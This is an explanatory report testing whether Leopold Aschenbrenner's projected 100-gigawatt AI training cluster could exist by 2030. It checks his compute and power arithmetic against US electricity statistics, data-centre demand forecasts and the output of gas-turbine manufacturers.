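# Feasibility of a 100-gigawatt AI training cluster by around 2030

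## What is the 100-gigawatt cluster, and where does the figure come from?

The 100-gigawatt cluster is a hypothetical AI supercomputer that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, projected in June 2024 for around 2030. It would be a training cluster, a set of AI chips networked to train one model together. A gigawatt (GW) is a billion watts, roughly the output of one large nuclear reactor, so the cluster would draw about as much power as a hundred reactors produce. Aschenbrenner estimated that the largest cluster of 2024 used about a thousandth as much power.

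Aschenbrenner made the projection in *IIIa. Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, a chapter of his 165-page essay series *Situational Awareness*. He had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which looked for ways to align AI systems much smarter than the people supervising them. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (Dubach, 2026) relays his account that OpenAI dismissed him in spring 2024 after he shared a security memo with its board. He went on to run an AI-focused hedge fund, also named Situational Awareness, which lost most of its value in July 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Leopold Aschenbrenner's AI fund lost most of its value*). In November he was exploring plans to rebuild it, according to Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch*. The losses are weak evidence about the cluster either way, because a fund can lose money on badly timed trades even when its manager's forecasts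 are right.

### From GPT-4 to 100 million chips

The essay starts from the cluster OpenAI used to train GPT-4, which finished training in August 2022. Outside estimates put that cluster at about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips. Nvidia's next chip, the H100, does two to three times the work of an A100, so Aschenbrenner counts the cluster as roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one H100 at peak performance, whichever chip supplies it.

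He estimates the cluster's cost in two ways. Renting 25,000 A100s at $1 an hour for two to three years would cost between $440 million and $660 million. Buying 10,000 H100s at $25,000 each would cost $250 million, and because chips make up about half the cost of a cluster, the total would be about $500 million, which is within the range of the rental estimate.

The growth rate comes from an earlier chapter, *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*. There Aschenbrenner draws on estimates by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, and concludes that the computation used to train frontier models has grown by about half an order of magnitude a year for a decade and a half. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten. Half of one is the square root of ten, about 3.2, so two years of growth multiply the total by ten. Applied to the GPT-4 cluster, the trend gives these rows, every figure in them approximate:

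| Year | Growth since GPT-4 | H100-equivalents | Cost | Power | Aschenbrenner's comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | – | 10,000 | $500 million | 10 MW | 10,000 average homes |
| 2024 | 10× | 100,000 | billions | 100 MW | 100,000 homes |
| 2026 | 100× | 1 million | tens of billions | 1 GW | the Hoover Dam, or a large nuclear reactor |
| 2028 | 1,000× | 10 million | hundreds of billions | 10 GW | a small or medium-sized US state |
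| 2030 | 10,000× | 100 million | over $1 trillion | 100 GW | over 20% of US electricity production |

The power figure in the last row is a single multiplication:

10,000 H100-equivalents × 10,000 (growth over eight years) × 1 kilowatt each = 100 million kilowatts = 100 GW.

Cost is the only column that grows less than tenfold per row. Ten thousand times $500 million would be $5 trillion. Aschenbrenner assumes that the computing a dollar buys will increase by about 35% a year, and writes that this gives the $1 trillion. But over the full eight years, 35% a year compounds to a factor of 11, which would reduce the cost to about $450 billion. Counted only from 2024, it compounds to a factor of six, and the cost is about $830 billion. His $1 trillion is somewhat higher than either result. He does have a reason to estimate high, because the owner of a cluster this large would have to pay for new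 power plants, while the owner of a small one buys electricity from existing plants.

The growth rate deserves more suspicion than its long record suggests, because eight years of compounding magnify any error in it. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of the leading AI supercomputers had doubled every nine months, or grown about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, performance grows 1,600-fold over eight years instead of 10,000-fold. Starting from GPT-4's cluster, this gives 16 million H100-equivalents in 2030, which would need 16 GW at the same kilowatt each. The gap arises partly because Aschenbrenner takes a trend in the computation used for training runs and applies it to the size of the machine, although a run can also use more computation by lasting longer. The same paper finds that the computation used in the largest training runs grows four- to fivefold a year,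 so his half an order of magnitude is somewhat low for runs but high for machines.

### One kilowatt per chip

Every entry in the power column, from 2022 to 2030, uses 1 kilowatt (kW) per H100-equivalent. An H100 draws 700 watts by itself, but the essay cites an estimate from SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, of about 1,400 watts per H100 once servers, network, storage and cooling are included. Aschenbrenner uses 1 kW as a round number. At 1.4 kW, the 2030 cluster would need 140 GW.

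The 1,400 watts per chip also cover less than Aschenbrenner supposes. The figure comes from *AI Datacenter Energy Dilemma* (Patel, Nishball and Ontiveros, 2024), which adds up the load of Nvidia's standard H100 system. A server with eight H100s draws about 10,200 watts in normal operation, or 1,275 per chip: 700 for the chip itself and 575 for its share of the server's ordinary processors, memory and network hardware. Storage, management servers and the switches that link the servers raise this to 1,389 watts per chip. All of this is IT power, the power that computing hardware needs. Aschenbrenner mentions cooling among the extras, but *AI Datacenter Energy Dilemma* adds cooling separately, after this sum.

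Facility power is the total that the power supply has to deliver, which includes IT power, cooling, lighting and losses in the electrical equipment. Patel and colleagues write that most designs for AI data centres aim for a ratio of facility power to IT power below 1.3, while Epoch AI uses 1.4 for a site running at its peak. One entry in Epoch AI's database lists OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas, at 206 MW of IT power and 288 MW of facility power, a ratio of about 1.4. With a ratio between 1.2 and 1.4, a real H100 needs 1.7 to 1.9 kW of facility power, so a hundred million of them would need 170 to 190 GW.

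Given the growth trend, the 100 GW figure depends on each H100-equivalent still drawing one kilowatt in 2030. But an H100-equivalent is a unit of computing, and the 2030 cluster will use newer chips that do more computing per watt. If those chips needed a quarter of a kilowatt to do the work of one H100, the same 100 million H100-equivalents would run on 25 GW. One of the essay's own examples is already below one kilowatt. As a sign that the build-out was under way, Aschenbrenner mentions a rumoured cluster in Kuwait with 1.4 million H100-equivalents on 1 GW, which is about 0.7 kW each.

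He expects little relief from more efficient chips. Designers have made AI chips more efficient by specialising them, partly by having them calculate with less precise numbers. Once they reach the lowest workable precision, he argues, further gains will come mostly from improvements in the manufacturing process, which are slow. He concedes that designers might trade speed for efficiency as power becomes scarce. His pessimism about efficiency seems at odds with his assumption that price will improve by 35% a year. Together, the two assumptions reduce the cost of a gigawatt of cluster from $50 billion in 2022 to $10 billion in 2030.

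In a note to the table, Aschenbrenner says that if an unexpected breakthrough in efficiency arrived, he would expect developers to use the same amount of power and get more computing out of it. This reverses the reasoning in the table, where the power follows from the compute trend. In the note, developers buy 100 GW in any case, and the amount of computing depends on how good the chips are. This may well be right, since developers who find more computing useful have little reason to stop at a trend line. But it needs a separate argument about how much power they will want and can pay for, which a trend in training compute does not provide. If the note's reasoning holds, better chips alone cannot refute the 100 GW figure.

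### Power, energy and the capacity of a power plant

A gigawatt measures the rate of energy use, so the energy used over a period is that rate multiplied by the time. One gigawatt running for a year of 8,760 hours uses 8.76 terawatt-hours (TWh), and 100 GW uses 876 TWh. The U.S. Energy Information Administration's *How much electricity does a power plant generate?* gives 876,000 megawatt-hours a year for a 100 MW plant that never stops, which is a thousandth as much. The "over 20%" in the essay's table is 876 TWh divided by annual US electricity production of about 4,250 TWh.

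Most power plants do not run at full capacity all year. A plant's nameplate capacity is the most it can produce at one moment. The generator's manufacturer sets it to keep the machine within its design limits for heat, according to the U.S. Energy Information Administration. The capacity factor is average output divided by nameplate capacity. The Hoover Dam, Aschenbrenner's yardstick for 1 GW, has a nameplate capacity of 2,074 MW and generates an average of about 4 TWh a year, according to the Bureau of Reclamation's *The Colorado River and Hoover Dam*. Its average output is therefore 0.46 GW, a capacity factor of 22%. A 1 GW cluster running continuously would use more than twice as much electricity in a year as the dam typically generates.

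A worked example from Patel and colleagues shows how IT power, facility power and average power are related. They take a data centre with 20,480 H100s at 1,389 watts each, so its IT power is 28.4 MW. With a facility-to-IT ratio of 1.25, facility power is 35.6 MW at full load. Chips are idle some of the time, so at 80% utilisation the site draws about 28.4 MW on average, or roughly 249,000 megawatt-hours over the year.

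A wind farm would need a nameplate capacity of about 83 MW to generate that much energy, based on the 34.2% average capacity factor of US wind farms in 2025, according to figures that North American Clean Energy took from federal statistics. The farm would generate enough energy over a year, but the data centre would lose power on a still evening. To keep it running, the operator needs firm capacity, which the Georgia Public Service Commission's *Glossary of Electric Terms* defines as capacity that is available at all times under a guaranteed commitment, even in adverse conditions. A 36 MW gas plant would cover the peak, with some spare capacity for when a generator is down for repair.

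A power plant can be reliable even if its capacity factor is low. The U.S. Energy Information Administration's *Electricity generation, capacity, and sales in the United States* explains that some gas turbines run at less than 15% because grid operators reserve them for the hours of highest demand. Those turbines can start when needed, whereas wind and solar plants stand idle because of the weather. For a cluster meant to run day and night, why a plant stands idle matters more than its capacity factor.

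Epoch AI estimates that the large AI data centres it tracks consume 60% to 80% of their power capacity on average, because of idle time and maintenance. The essay's figure of 876 TWh assumes 100%. Lower use would reduce the cluster's fuel bill, but its builders would still need enough firm capacity to run everything at once.

### The cluster and the rest of AI

The essay's second table, which is easy to confuse with the first, covers all AI computing in the world, including inference (running finished models for users). Aschenbrenner projects that total investment will roughly double each year, growing more slowly than the largest cluster, which triples yearly. He projects that total power use will reach 100% of US electricity production by 2030. He explains in a footnote that not all of this computing would be in the United States and that he uses US production only as a point of reference.

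At 4,250 TWh a year, US production averages 485 GW, which allows a comparison of the two tables:

| Year | World AI investment | Power for all AI, as a share of US production | The same in GW | Largest cluster | Cluster's share of all AI power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $150 billion | 1–2% | 5–10 | 0.1 GW | 1–2% |
| 2026 | $500 billion | 5% | 24 | 1 GW | 4% |
| 2028 | $2 trillion | 20% | 97 | 10 GW | 10% |
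| 2030 | $8 trillion | 100% | 485 | 100 GW | 21% |

The last column shows the largest cluster's share of AI power rising from 1–2% in 2024 to 20% in 2030, an assumption that neither table shows alone. Aschenbrenner attributes the rise to consolidation. Many companies now have large clusters, but he expects only a few leading laboratories to remain, with the biggest cluster absorbing more of the world's chips. If the industry stays spread over several rivals, or if inference keeps most of the chips, total AI power could grow as his second table projects without any cluster coming near 100 GW. The builder of a 100 GW cluster would also have to compete for turbines, gas and grid connections with the other 80% of AI, or at least the part of it in the United States.

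### How firmly Aschenbrenner holds the figure

He calls the numbers in both tables back-of-the-envelope calculations, and writes that a trillion dollars might buy about three times more computing than his last row shows. He is also less confident about the larger clusters. In the chapter on GPT-4 and AGI, he thinks a cluster costing tens of billions of dollars is very likely by the end of 2027 and one costing $100 billion or more is plausible. He gives no such odds for the trillion-dollar cluster. He writes that "the current trend" leads to it and that it might take "a national consortium" to build.

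This growth also depends on revenue, since companies will keep buying clusters ten times larger only if the previous ones earn enough. He supposes that a firm like Google or Microsoft could reach $100 billion a year in AI revenue by about 2026. Some of his evidence was thin when he wrote. He cites Amazon's purchase of a 1 GW data centre campus beside a nuclear plant, but three months earlier Patel and colleagues had noted that only a first 48 MW building was likely to open soon and that the full gigawatt would take many years.

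Aschenbrenner considers it "pretty likely" that a cluster costing about $100 billion or less will be enough for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. In his table, a $100 billion cluster falls between 1 and 10 GW. The 100 GW cluster would be for superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, or for AGI if AGI proves harder than he expects. His forecast for AGI could therefore hold even if nobody can build a 100 GW cluster by 2030.

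In a footnote, he adds that spreading the power over 100 locations would be a lot easier than finding it in one, and he names the feasibility of distributed training as a key uncertainty. The table does not depend on whether distributed training is feasible, but the difficulty of supplying the power does.

### The claims about feasibility

Aschenbrenner expects most readers to think 100 GW out of the question. His answer is that the United States could do it with natural gas, and that the cluster is "surprisingly doable". The essay backs this with claims specific enough to check:

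- **Electricity.** The cluster would use about 20% of current US generation, within six years, in a country whose generation had grown by barely 5% in the previous ten.
- **Gas.** The Marcellus and Utica shale fields around Pennsylvania already produce enough to generate just under 150 GW with ordinary generators, or 250 GW with combined-cycle plants, which also make power from their turbines' exhaust heat. Supplying the cluster from new production would take about 1,200 wells, and 40 drilling rigs could complete them in less than a year.
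- **Turbines.** Building enough generators and turbines would be "the harder part", though still achievable.
- **Cost.** Gas plants cost under $1,000 per kilowatt, so 100 GW of them would cost about $100 billion, a tenth of the price of the cluster.
- **Time.** A combined-cycle plant takes about two years to build, and simpler generators take less.

Aschenbrenner regards the remaining barriers as "entirely self-made". He blames the climate commitments of governments and technology companies for ruling out gas, and slow permitting for holding back everything else. If the country will not use gas, he writes, broad deregulation would allow very large solar and battery, small nuclear reactor and geothermal projects. He rates solar and batteries as possible but "rougher" than gas, and notes that a new gigawatt-scale nuclear plant takes a decade, longer than his six-year timeline.

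## How much of US electricity would it use?

Running continuously, the cluster would use 876 TWh a year, or 20.6% of the US production figure in Situational Awareness. Production has grown since then. In the November 2026 edition of its monthly *Short-Term Energy Outlook*, the U.S. Energy Information Administration forecasts that the US power sector will generate a record of almost 4,390 TWh that year. The cluster would use 20.0% of that.

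### Which total to divide by

The power sector consists of utilities and other companies whose main business is selling electricity. Some factories, hospitals and universities also run power plants, and with those included the U.S. Energy Information Administration (EIA) expects total US generation of 4,539 TWh in 2026. Sales to customers are lower than both this total and the power sector's generation, and EIA's September edition expected them to reach 4,135 TWh for the year. EIA explains that power lines lose some energy as heat, and that organisations with their own plants use most of the output themselves ("direct use").

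| Measure of US electricity | TWh a year | 876 TWh as a share of it | Cluster's share once the country generates 876 TWh more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner's figure | 4,250 | 20.6% | 17.1% |
| Power-sector generation, 2026 | 4,390 | 20.0% | 16.6% |
| Total generation, 2026 | 4,539 | 19.3% | 16.2% |
| Sales, 2026 | 4,135 | 21.2% | 17.5% |

The US would have to generate about 20% more electricity than it does now to run the cluster without reducing supply to other users. The cluster would then use about 17% of the larger total. Generation will also grow for other reasons before 2030. If it rises by 2% a year from the 4,595 TWh that EIA forecasts for 2027, it will reach about 4,880 TWh in 2030, and the cluster would require about 18% more than that.

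The choice between generation and sales matters more if the cluster has its own power plants. EIA's *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2025) defines direct use to include electricity that a commercial or industrial site generates and consumes itself. A cluster running on its own gas plants would therefore add 876 TWh to total generation but might add nothing to sales. A cluster supplied by the grid would add 876 TWh to sales and somewhat more to generation, because some electricity is lost in transmission.

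These figures assume that the cluster draws its full 100 GW at every hour. At 90% of capacity it would use 788 TWh a year, or 18% of power-sector generation in 2026, and at 80% it would use 701 TWh, or 16%. Epoch AI estimates that large AI data centres draw 60% to 80% of their capacity, and the bottom of that range gives 526 TWh, or 12%. Electricity use would be higher if the 100 GW covered only IT power, because cooling and electrical losses would raise the total to between 120 and 140 GW. A full year at that rate would take 24% to 28% of power-sector generation.

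The cluster would be an unusually large electricity customer even at the lower rates. American homes bought 1,515 TWh in 2025 and American industry bought 1,042 TWh, according to the U.S. Energy Information Administration. At full power, the cluster would use 58% as much as homes and 84% as much as industry.

### How fast demand is growing

US electricity sales rose from 3,762 TWh in 2016 to 4,058 TWh in 2025, according to EIA's *Electric Power Monthly* (2026). That increase of 296 TWh is about a third of what the cluster would need each year.

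Growth has picked up since, though the rate depends on the year and on whether one counts sales or generation. In September, EIA expected sales to rise by 76 TWh in 2027, to 4,211 TWh. The cluster's annual consumption would equal eleven and a half years of growth at that rate. In November, EIA forecast that total generation would rise by 114 TWh in 2026 but by only 56 TWh in 2027. The cluster's consumption would equal just under eight years of growth at the 2026 rate and almost sixteen at the 2027 rate. EIA attributes part of the 2026 increase to a hot summer and expects a milder one in 2027. Growth averages 85 TWh a year over the two years, and at that rate the cluster would use about ten years' worth.

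Adding 876 TWh in the four years from the end of 2026 to the end of 2030 would require an average increase of 219 TWh each year, all for one customer. That is nearly twice the increase expected for 2026.

The commercial sector, which includes data centres, accounts for much of the current growth. EIA expected commercial sales to grow by 3.3% in 2026 and 2.7% in 2027 (roughly 49 and 42 TWh). Enerdata's *US electricity consumption is expected to rise by 2%/year* (2026) reports that by October the agency had raised the 2026 figure to 3.7%. These forecasts imply an extra 42 to 55 TWh a year. Even if data centres accounted for all of this growth, they would add a constant load of only 5 to 6 GW to the grid each year. The true number could be higher, because sales figures exclude data centres that generate their own power.

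EIA describes US generation as relatively flat from the mid-2000s to the early 2020s, but demand was flat too, so there was little reason to build more power plants. The slow growth therefore doesn't prove that fast growth is impossible. Ostrovsky (2026) makes this argument for Epoch AI in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, adding that energy costs little compared with chips, so companies that can pay for the chips can probably pay for the power. That is a fair point about willingness to pay, but it leaves open how quickly manufacturers and construction crews could respond. The recent record doesn't show whether they could add 219 TWh of generation each year.

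### Compared with all AI data centres

Epoch AI estimates that all the AI chips the major manufacturers had sold worldwide by the end of 2025 would need about 30 GW, less than a third of what the 100 GW cluster would need. Epoch AI multiplied the number of chips of each type by their rated power, and then by 2.5 to cover servers, networking, cooling and other equipment. This is the power needed to run every chip at full power at once, so actual consumption is lower. If the chips average 60% to 80% of that capacity, they draw 18 to 24 GW.

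Aschenbrenner's second table implies about 24 GW for all AI in 2026, which looks roughly right two years after he wrote. But in the same table, total AI power reaches about 485 GW in 2030, and forecasts for the United States are far below what that would require.

*Scaling Intelligence* (2025), by the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) and Epoch AI, put US AI capacity at 5 GW in August 2025 and projected more than 50 GW by 2030. It compared estimates based on chip deliveries, large technology companies' capital spending, and data centre records, which gave broadly similar results. The 5 GW figure looks low beside Epoch AI's figure of 30 GW worldwide a few months later, since a large share of AI computing is in the United States. Some of the gap may be chips that customers had bought but not yet switched on.

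Forecasts from 2026 are higher, but two of them cover all data centres, including those that host websites and store files. EPRI's *Powering Intelligence 2026 FAQs* (2026) uses lists of construction projects. Its low scenario assumes that most projects now under construction and a quarter of those in advanced planning will be operating by 2030. Its high scenario includes all projects under construction or in advanced planning and 30% of those in early planning. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (2026) starts from planned shipments of computing equipment and models how much electricity each device and its cooling will use. Ostrovsky extends the recent trend of AI data centres' power requirements roughly doubling every year.

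| Forecast for the United States in 2030 | What it covers | Energy | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPRI and Epoch AI, August 2025 | AI data centres | – | over 50 GW of capacity |
| EPRI, February 2026 | all data centres | 380–790 TWh | 45–94 GW |
| Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, June 2026 | all data centres | 521–843 TWh, central estimate 649 | 59–96 GW on average |
| Ostrovsky, July 2026 | AI data centres | – | 100 GW |
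| The 100 GW cluster at full power | one cluster | 876 TWh | 100 GW |

The cluster would use more electricity than Berkeley Lab's upper bound for all US data centres combined. Only Ostrovsky's projection reaches 100 GW of AI, and that total covers every company's AI data centres. The projection has capacity doubling every year, so a one-year delay would halve the figure. Even if US AI did reach 100 GW, a largest cluster with the one-fifth share implied by Aschenbrenner's tables would draw 20 GW. EPRI forecasts that a single training run in 2030 would draw a little over 4 GW.

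The percentages in these forecasts are harder to compare than the terawatt-hours because they imply different totals for US electricity. Berkeley Lab puts its 649 TWh at 11.8% of US electricity in 2030, which implies a total of about 5,500 TWh. EPRI puts 790 TWh at 17%, which implies about 4,650 TWh. The same 876 TWh cluster would use 16% of Berkeley Lab's total and 19% of EPRI's.

### Whether the forecasts are too high

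Critics have some reason to think that forecasts of data centre demand are too high. Developers announce far more capacity than they will soon use, and EPRI warns against treating announced capacity as a forecast of near-term peak demand. New data centres take several years to fill up, and their actual peak is usually well below their stated maximum. EPRI discounts the project lists for these reasons, but the discounts are a matter of judgement, and its high scenario is twice its low one.

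Official forecasts have also fallen. Utility Dive reported that EIA cut its estimate of 2026 generation from 4,382 to 4,327 TWh after looking at how much demand from large customers had arrived, particularly in Texas. In September 2026, EIA cut its 2027 sales forecast for the region that includes Texas from 829 to 790 TWh, a reduction equal to a constant load of about 4.5 GW. By then, Texas had paused connecting new data centres while regulators audited the proposed projects.

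A similar dispute concerns the mid-Atlantic and Midwest, where wholesale electricity prices rose by 76% in a year. An independent market monitor attributed up to a quarter of the rise to the data centre build-out. According to Ostrovsky, some industry observers instead blame flawed forecasts by the regional grid operator, rather than a large increase in data centres' electricity use. They point to Texas, where prices depend less on forecasts and rose much less. This is a reason to distrust the regional operator's forecasts, but it is little evidence about demand in 2030.

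Forecasts have also been too low. In January 2026, EIA's *Solar power generation drives electricity generation growth over the next two years* (2026) forecast that power-sector generation would grow 1.1% that year. By November the agency expected 2.7%, and its estimate of 4,390 TWh was higher than the one it had earlier cut. EPRI's 2026 projections are about 60% higher than its 2024 projections, mainly because developers had announced or started many more projects.

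The criticism that forecasts are inflated applies most to those based on announcements. Berkeley Lab's method avoids this problem because companies that order servers have committed money to them, yet its central estimate is still near the middle of EPRI's range. Its weakness is that it must also assume how intensively companies will use their chips, which is at least as uncertain as how many they will buy. Assuming fewer installed machines lowers the 2030 total from 649 to 578 TWh, while assuming that AI servers run harder and draw more power when idle raises it to 782 TWh.

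Lower forecasts of data centre demand make the 100 GW cluster look less feasible. In EPRI's low scenario, all US data centres together need 45 GW in 2030, less than half of what the cluster alone would need.

### The yearly peak and the capacity to spare

Grid operators need enough capacity for the hour of highest demand in the year, which an annual total doesn't show. That hour often comes late on a hot afternoon, when air conditioners are running. If a cluster runs day and night and takes 100 GW from the grid, it raises that peak by 100 GW.

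The United States had 1,281 GW of power plants at the end of 2025, according to the U.S. Energy Information Administration. They generated 4,429 TWh that year, an average of 506 GW, or 40% of capacity. The rest is not all available when needed, because idle wind and solar plants cannot generate on demand. The gas and oil plants that grid operators keep in reserve could supply a very large new customer on a mild spring night, although those built for peak hours are relatively inefficient and expensive to run. Most of these reserve plants are already in use on the hottest afternoon of the year.

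The grid is short of capacity only during a small number of hours, so a customer willing to use less power in those hours could avoid much of the shortage. Ostrovsky reports that the grid could free up 76 GW if data centres cut their annual energy use by 0.25% by partly shutting down at peak times. For a cluster that otherwise runs constantly, that means 22 hours a year at a complete stop, or 44 hours at half power.

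That is a small loss compared with the 20% to 40% of capacity that AI data centres already leave unused on average, but it could come at a bad time. CSIS's *The AI Power Surge* notes that owners try to run as close to full capacity as they can around the clock to earn a return on expensive equipment, and a heatwave may arrive in the middle of a training run. On-site batteries or generators would let the cluster keep computing while drawing less from the grid. Ostrovsky says data centres would already be providing such flexibility if it were easy.

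The 76 GW is also spread across the whole country, and every other new data centre could use part of it. Even if the cluster got all of it, its builders would need 24 GW of new firm capacity. If the cluster could not reduce its load at all, they would need close to 100 GW.

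## How many gas-fired power plants would it need, and can they be made in time?

Aschenbrenner proposes supplying this capacity with natural gas. A modern combined-cycle block has two gas turbines and a steam turbine that runs on their exhaust heat. Each block produces about 1.2 GW, so 100 GW would take about 83 blocks, or about 167 gas turbines. If the 100 GW covered only IT power, the fleet would have to be 20% to 40% larger.

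### How much reserve the cluster would need

Eighty-three blocks would be enough only if they all ran at full output all the time. Turbines break down and need regular overhauls. *Ansaldo Returns to U.S. Gas Turbine Market* (Sonal Patel, 2026) quotes Scott Strazik, chief executive of the turbine maker GE Vernova, who says the company's largest turbines have a major outage every four years when they run constantly. With 167 turbines, operators would start about 42 of these overhauls a year. Hot weather also cuts output, because hot air is thinner and a turbine draws in less of it.

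To estimate the reserve roughly, suppose that 4% of the blocks are broken down at any moment, a hot afternoon cuts the output of the others by 10%, and operators schedule all overhauls for cooler months. Each working block then delivers 1.08 GW, and the cluster needs 97 blocks, or 116 GW of nameplate capacity, to get 100 GW on an average hot afternoon.

If blocks break down independently, the number out on a given afternoon averages about four, with a standard deviation of about two. Allowing for afternoons three standard deviations above the average raises the fleet to 103 blocks, or 124 GW. The fleet would need about 116 GW with a breakdown rate of 2% and slightly milder heat, and about 128 GW with a rate of 6%, so a range of 115 to 130 GW seems reasonable. A cluster that could slow down for a few hours would need less.

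A cluster with no grid connection would need more plants, because a pipeline failure or a design fault in one turbine model could stop many blocks together, and the cluster could not draw power from the grid to make up the loss. GW Ranch, an off-grid project in Texas, has a permit for 7.65 GW of gas generation, according to Sonal Patel, and its developer plans to supply about 5 GW to data centres. At the same ratio, a 100 GW cluster would have about 150 GW of plants, although some of GW Ranch's surplus may be for later growth.

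### Smaller turbines, engines and fuel cells

Combined-cycle blocks use the least fuel, but they are slow to obtain. Developers who need power sooner have three main alternatives. An aeroderivative is a small turbine based on a jet engine. A piston engine is like a very large car engine that drives a generator. A fuel cell turns gas into electricity through a chemical reaction, without burning it. The sizes and efficiencies below are typical round figures. Efficiency is the share of the fuel's energy that becomes electricity.

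| Generator | Typical unit | Efficiency | Units for 100 GW, without reserve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined-cycle block | 1.2 GW | 60% | 83 |
| Aeroderivative turbine | 50 MW | 40% | 2,000 |
| Piston engine | 20 MW or less | 45–50% | 5,000 or more |
| Fuel cell | 0.3 MW | 50–60% | over 300,000 |

Small units need less backup capacity, because losing one removes little power. They also enter service sooner. GE Vernova says an operator can commission an aeroderivative in about six months, while a large turbine may need 18 months of site work after it leaves the factory. Strazik describes aeroderivatives as "buying customer time" until the larger machines are ready.

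Aeroderivatives are faster to deploy, but at 40% efficiency they burn 50% more gas than a combined-cycle block for the same electricity. They also cost more to buy. Ehsan (2026), in *AI Data Centers Have Driven Gas Turbine Prices Up 50%*, reports that a larger share of aeroderivatives helped raise GE Vernova's average price per kilowatt. Piston engines cost roughly as much per kilowatt as a combined-cycle plant, and fuel cells generally cost considerably more.

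Small turbines do little to relieve the shortage of large ones. GE Vernova took orders for 61 small aeroderivative turbines in the second quarter of 2026, according to Turbomachinery International's *GE Vernova's Gas Turbine Backlog Hits 116 GW* (2026). At 30 to 50 MW each, they total 2 to 3 GW. Small turbines also need cast blades, as large ones do, and an industry source quoted in Instrumental's *Turbine Manufacturing is a Limiting Factor in the AI Datacenter Build Out* calls casting the bottleneck for both.

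Engines and fuel cells avoid that bottleneck because they have no turbine blades, but the fuel cell industry is small. Bloom Energy, a leading maker, said in 2025 that it would double its factory capacity to 2 GW a year by the end of 2026. Even at five times that capacity, or 10 GW a year, it would produce only 40 GW from 2027 through 2030.

### What the turbine makers can deliver

GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries dominate the market for large gas turbines. They report firm orders and slot reservations, which are deposits that hold a future place on the production line.

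GE Vernova has raised its gas turbine output from 15 GW to 20 GW a year. It shipped 3 GW in the second quarter of 2026 (Jaffe, 2026) and 5 GW in the third. By then its contracts had grown from 83 GW at the end of 2025 (GE Vernova, 2026) to 122 GW, about five years of its planned output, and it was selling slots for 2032.

Siemens Energy expected to ship 15 to 16 GW of gas turbines in the year to September 2026. Its customers wait three years or more for delivery (Penrod, 2026, *Siemens' gas turbine backlog nears 70 GW as company expands manufacturing*).

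Mitsubishi says it has a backlog of 80 large turbines totalling 35 GW. Delivering them all by the end of 2030 would mean about 8 GW a year. Its managers in Tokyo said in August that projects under discussion would typically get their turbines in 2030 or 2031. But in S&P Global's *Mitsubishi Power gas turbine orders stretch to 2030 amid AI, security demand* (2026), Javier Cavada, who runs the power business in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, spoke of contracts for 2031 to 2034.

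| Maker | Output a year | Under contract | Delivery of new orders | Expansion plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GE Vernova | about 20 GW | 122 GW, with reservations | up to 2032 | 24 GW in 2028, 30 GW in 2030 |
| Siemens Energy | 15–16 GW | 69 GW firm, 26 GW reserved | three years or more | from 35 large turbines a year to over 50 by 2028 |
| Mitsubishi | about 8 GW (estimate) | 35 GW of large turbines | 2030–31, or 2031–34 | 30% more by fiscal 2028, later perhaps double the 2024 volume |

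Mitsubishi's backlog averages about 440 MW per turbine, which is roughly what a large gas turbine produces alone. The makers' totals therefore seem to leave out the steam turbines, which produce a third of a combined-cycle block's output. If so, a 124 GW combined-cycle fleet needs about 83 GW of gas turbines, plus 41 GW of steam turbines. This makes the task considerably easier than comparing the makers' totals with 124 GW suggests. Plants without steam turbines would need the full 124 GW of gas turbines.

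Given 18 months of site work, a large turbine has to ship by mid-2029 to be running by the end of 2030. If GE Vernova keeps to its expansion plan, Siemens Energy reaches about 20 GW a year in 2027, and Mitsubishi rises from 8 to 10 GW a year, the three companies would ship about 130 GW worldwide between January 2027 and June 2029.

About half of this might go to the United States. Siemens Energy expects the country to account for roughly half of world demand, and possibly more if data centres grow quickly. In 2025, makers booked 51 GW of large turbines for US customers, out of worldwide orders of just over 100 GW (Luckow 2026, *Global gas turbine demand enters new growth cycle*). If the US share is half of 130 GW, or 65 GW, the cluster would fall short of the 83 GW it needs even if it got every turbine sent to the country.

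One buyer could get only part of that. A quarter of the US share would be about 16 GW of gas turbines, enough for 24 GW of combined-cycle plants, or a fifth of the fleet. Data centres account for a fifth to a quarter of the makers' business, so that would be about as much as all US data centres might otherwise receive. Small turbines, engines and fuel cells could perhaps add another 10 GW. One very determined buyer could plausibly have 20 to 35 GW of new gas capacity running by the end of 2030.

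S&P Global's analysts expect 85 GW of gas-fired projects to come online in North America through 2030. The cluster's gas plants would have almost 1.5 times that capacity.

Moving the deadline for running the plants to the end of 2032 would help a great deal, because two more years of production at about 60 GW a year would bring the worldwide total to 250 GW. The cluster would then need two thirds of the US half, rather than more than all of it. That is still far more than one customer is likely to get.

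Actual production could be higher or lower than planned. Luckow expects makers' capacity to grow by only about 30% by 2030, while GE Vernova alone plans an increase of 50%. Jaffe cites an analyst at BNP Paribas who thinks GE Vernova's last step to 30 GW depends on firm future orders. The company's new orders and reservations fell from 20 GW in the second quarter of 2026 to 11 GW in the third, and Martucci (2026), in *GE Vernova in $9B deal to buy high-voltage manufacturer*, reports that Strazik acknowledged the slowdown to investors. Weaker demand would free some production slots for a cluster builder, but it would also weaken the case for new factories. Other companies may make up part of any shortfall. Italy's Ansaldo Energia is returning to the US market, and Siemens Energy expects more competitors in medium-sized turbines.

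### How much gas generation data centres have bought

About a fifth of GE Vernova's roughly 100 gas customers are buying for data centres, according to Ehsan. *The Gigawatt Era* (Bigica, 2026) puts data centres at about a quarter of Siemens Energy's order book. If data centres also account for a fifth of GE Vernova's contracted capacity, the two companies have contracts for roughly 40 GW of turbines linked to data centres worldwide.

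Some of these turbines will go to plants that feed the grid, and the makers do not publish a separate total for on-site plants. GW Ranch's 7.65 GW shows how large individual plans have become, but a permit does not mean that the developer has all the turbines or has them running.

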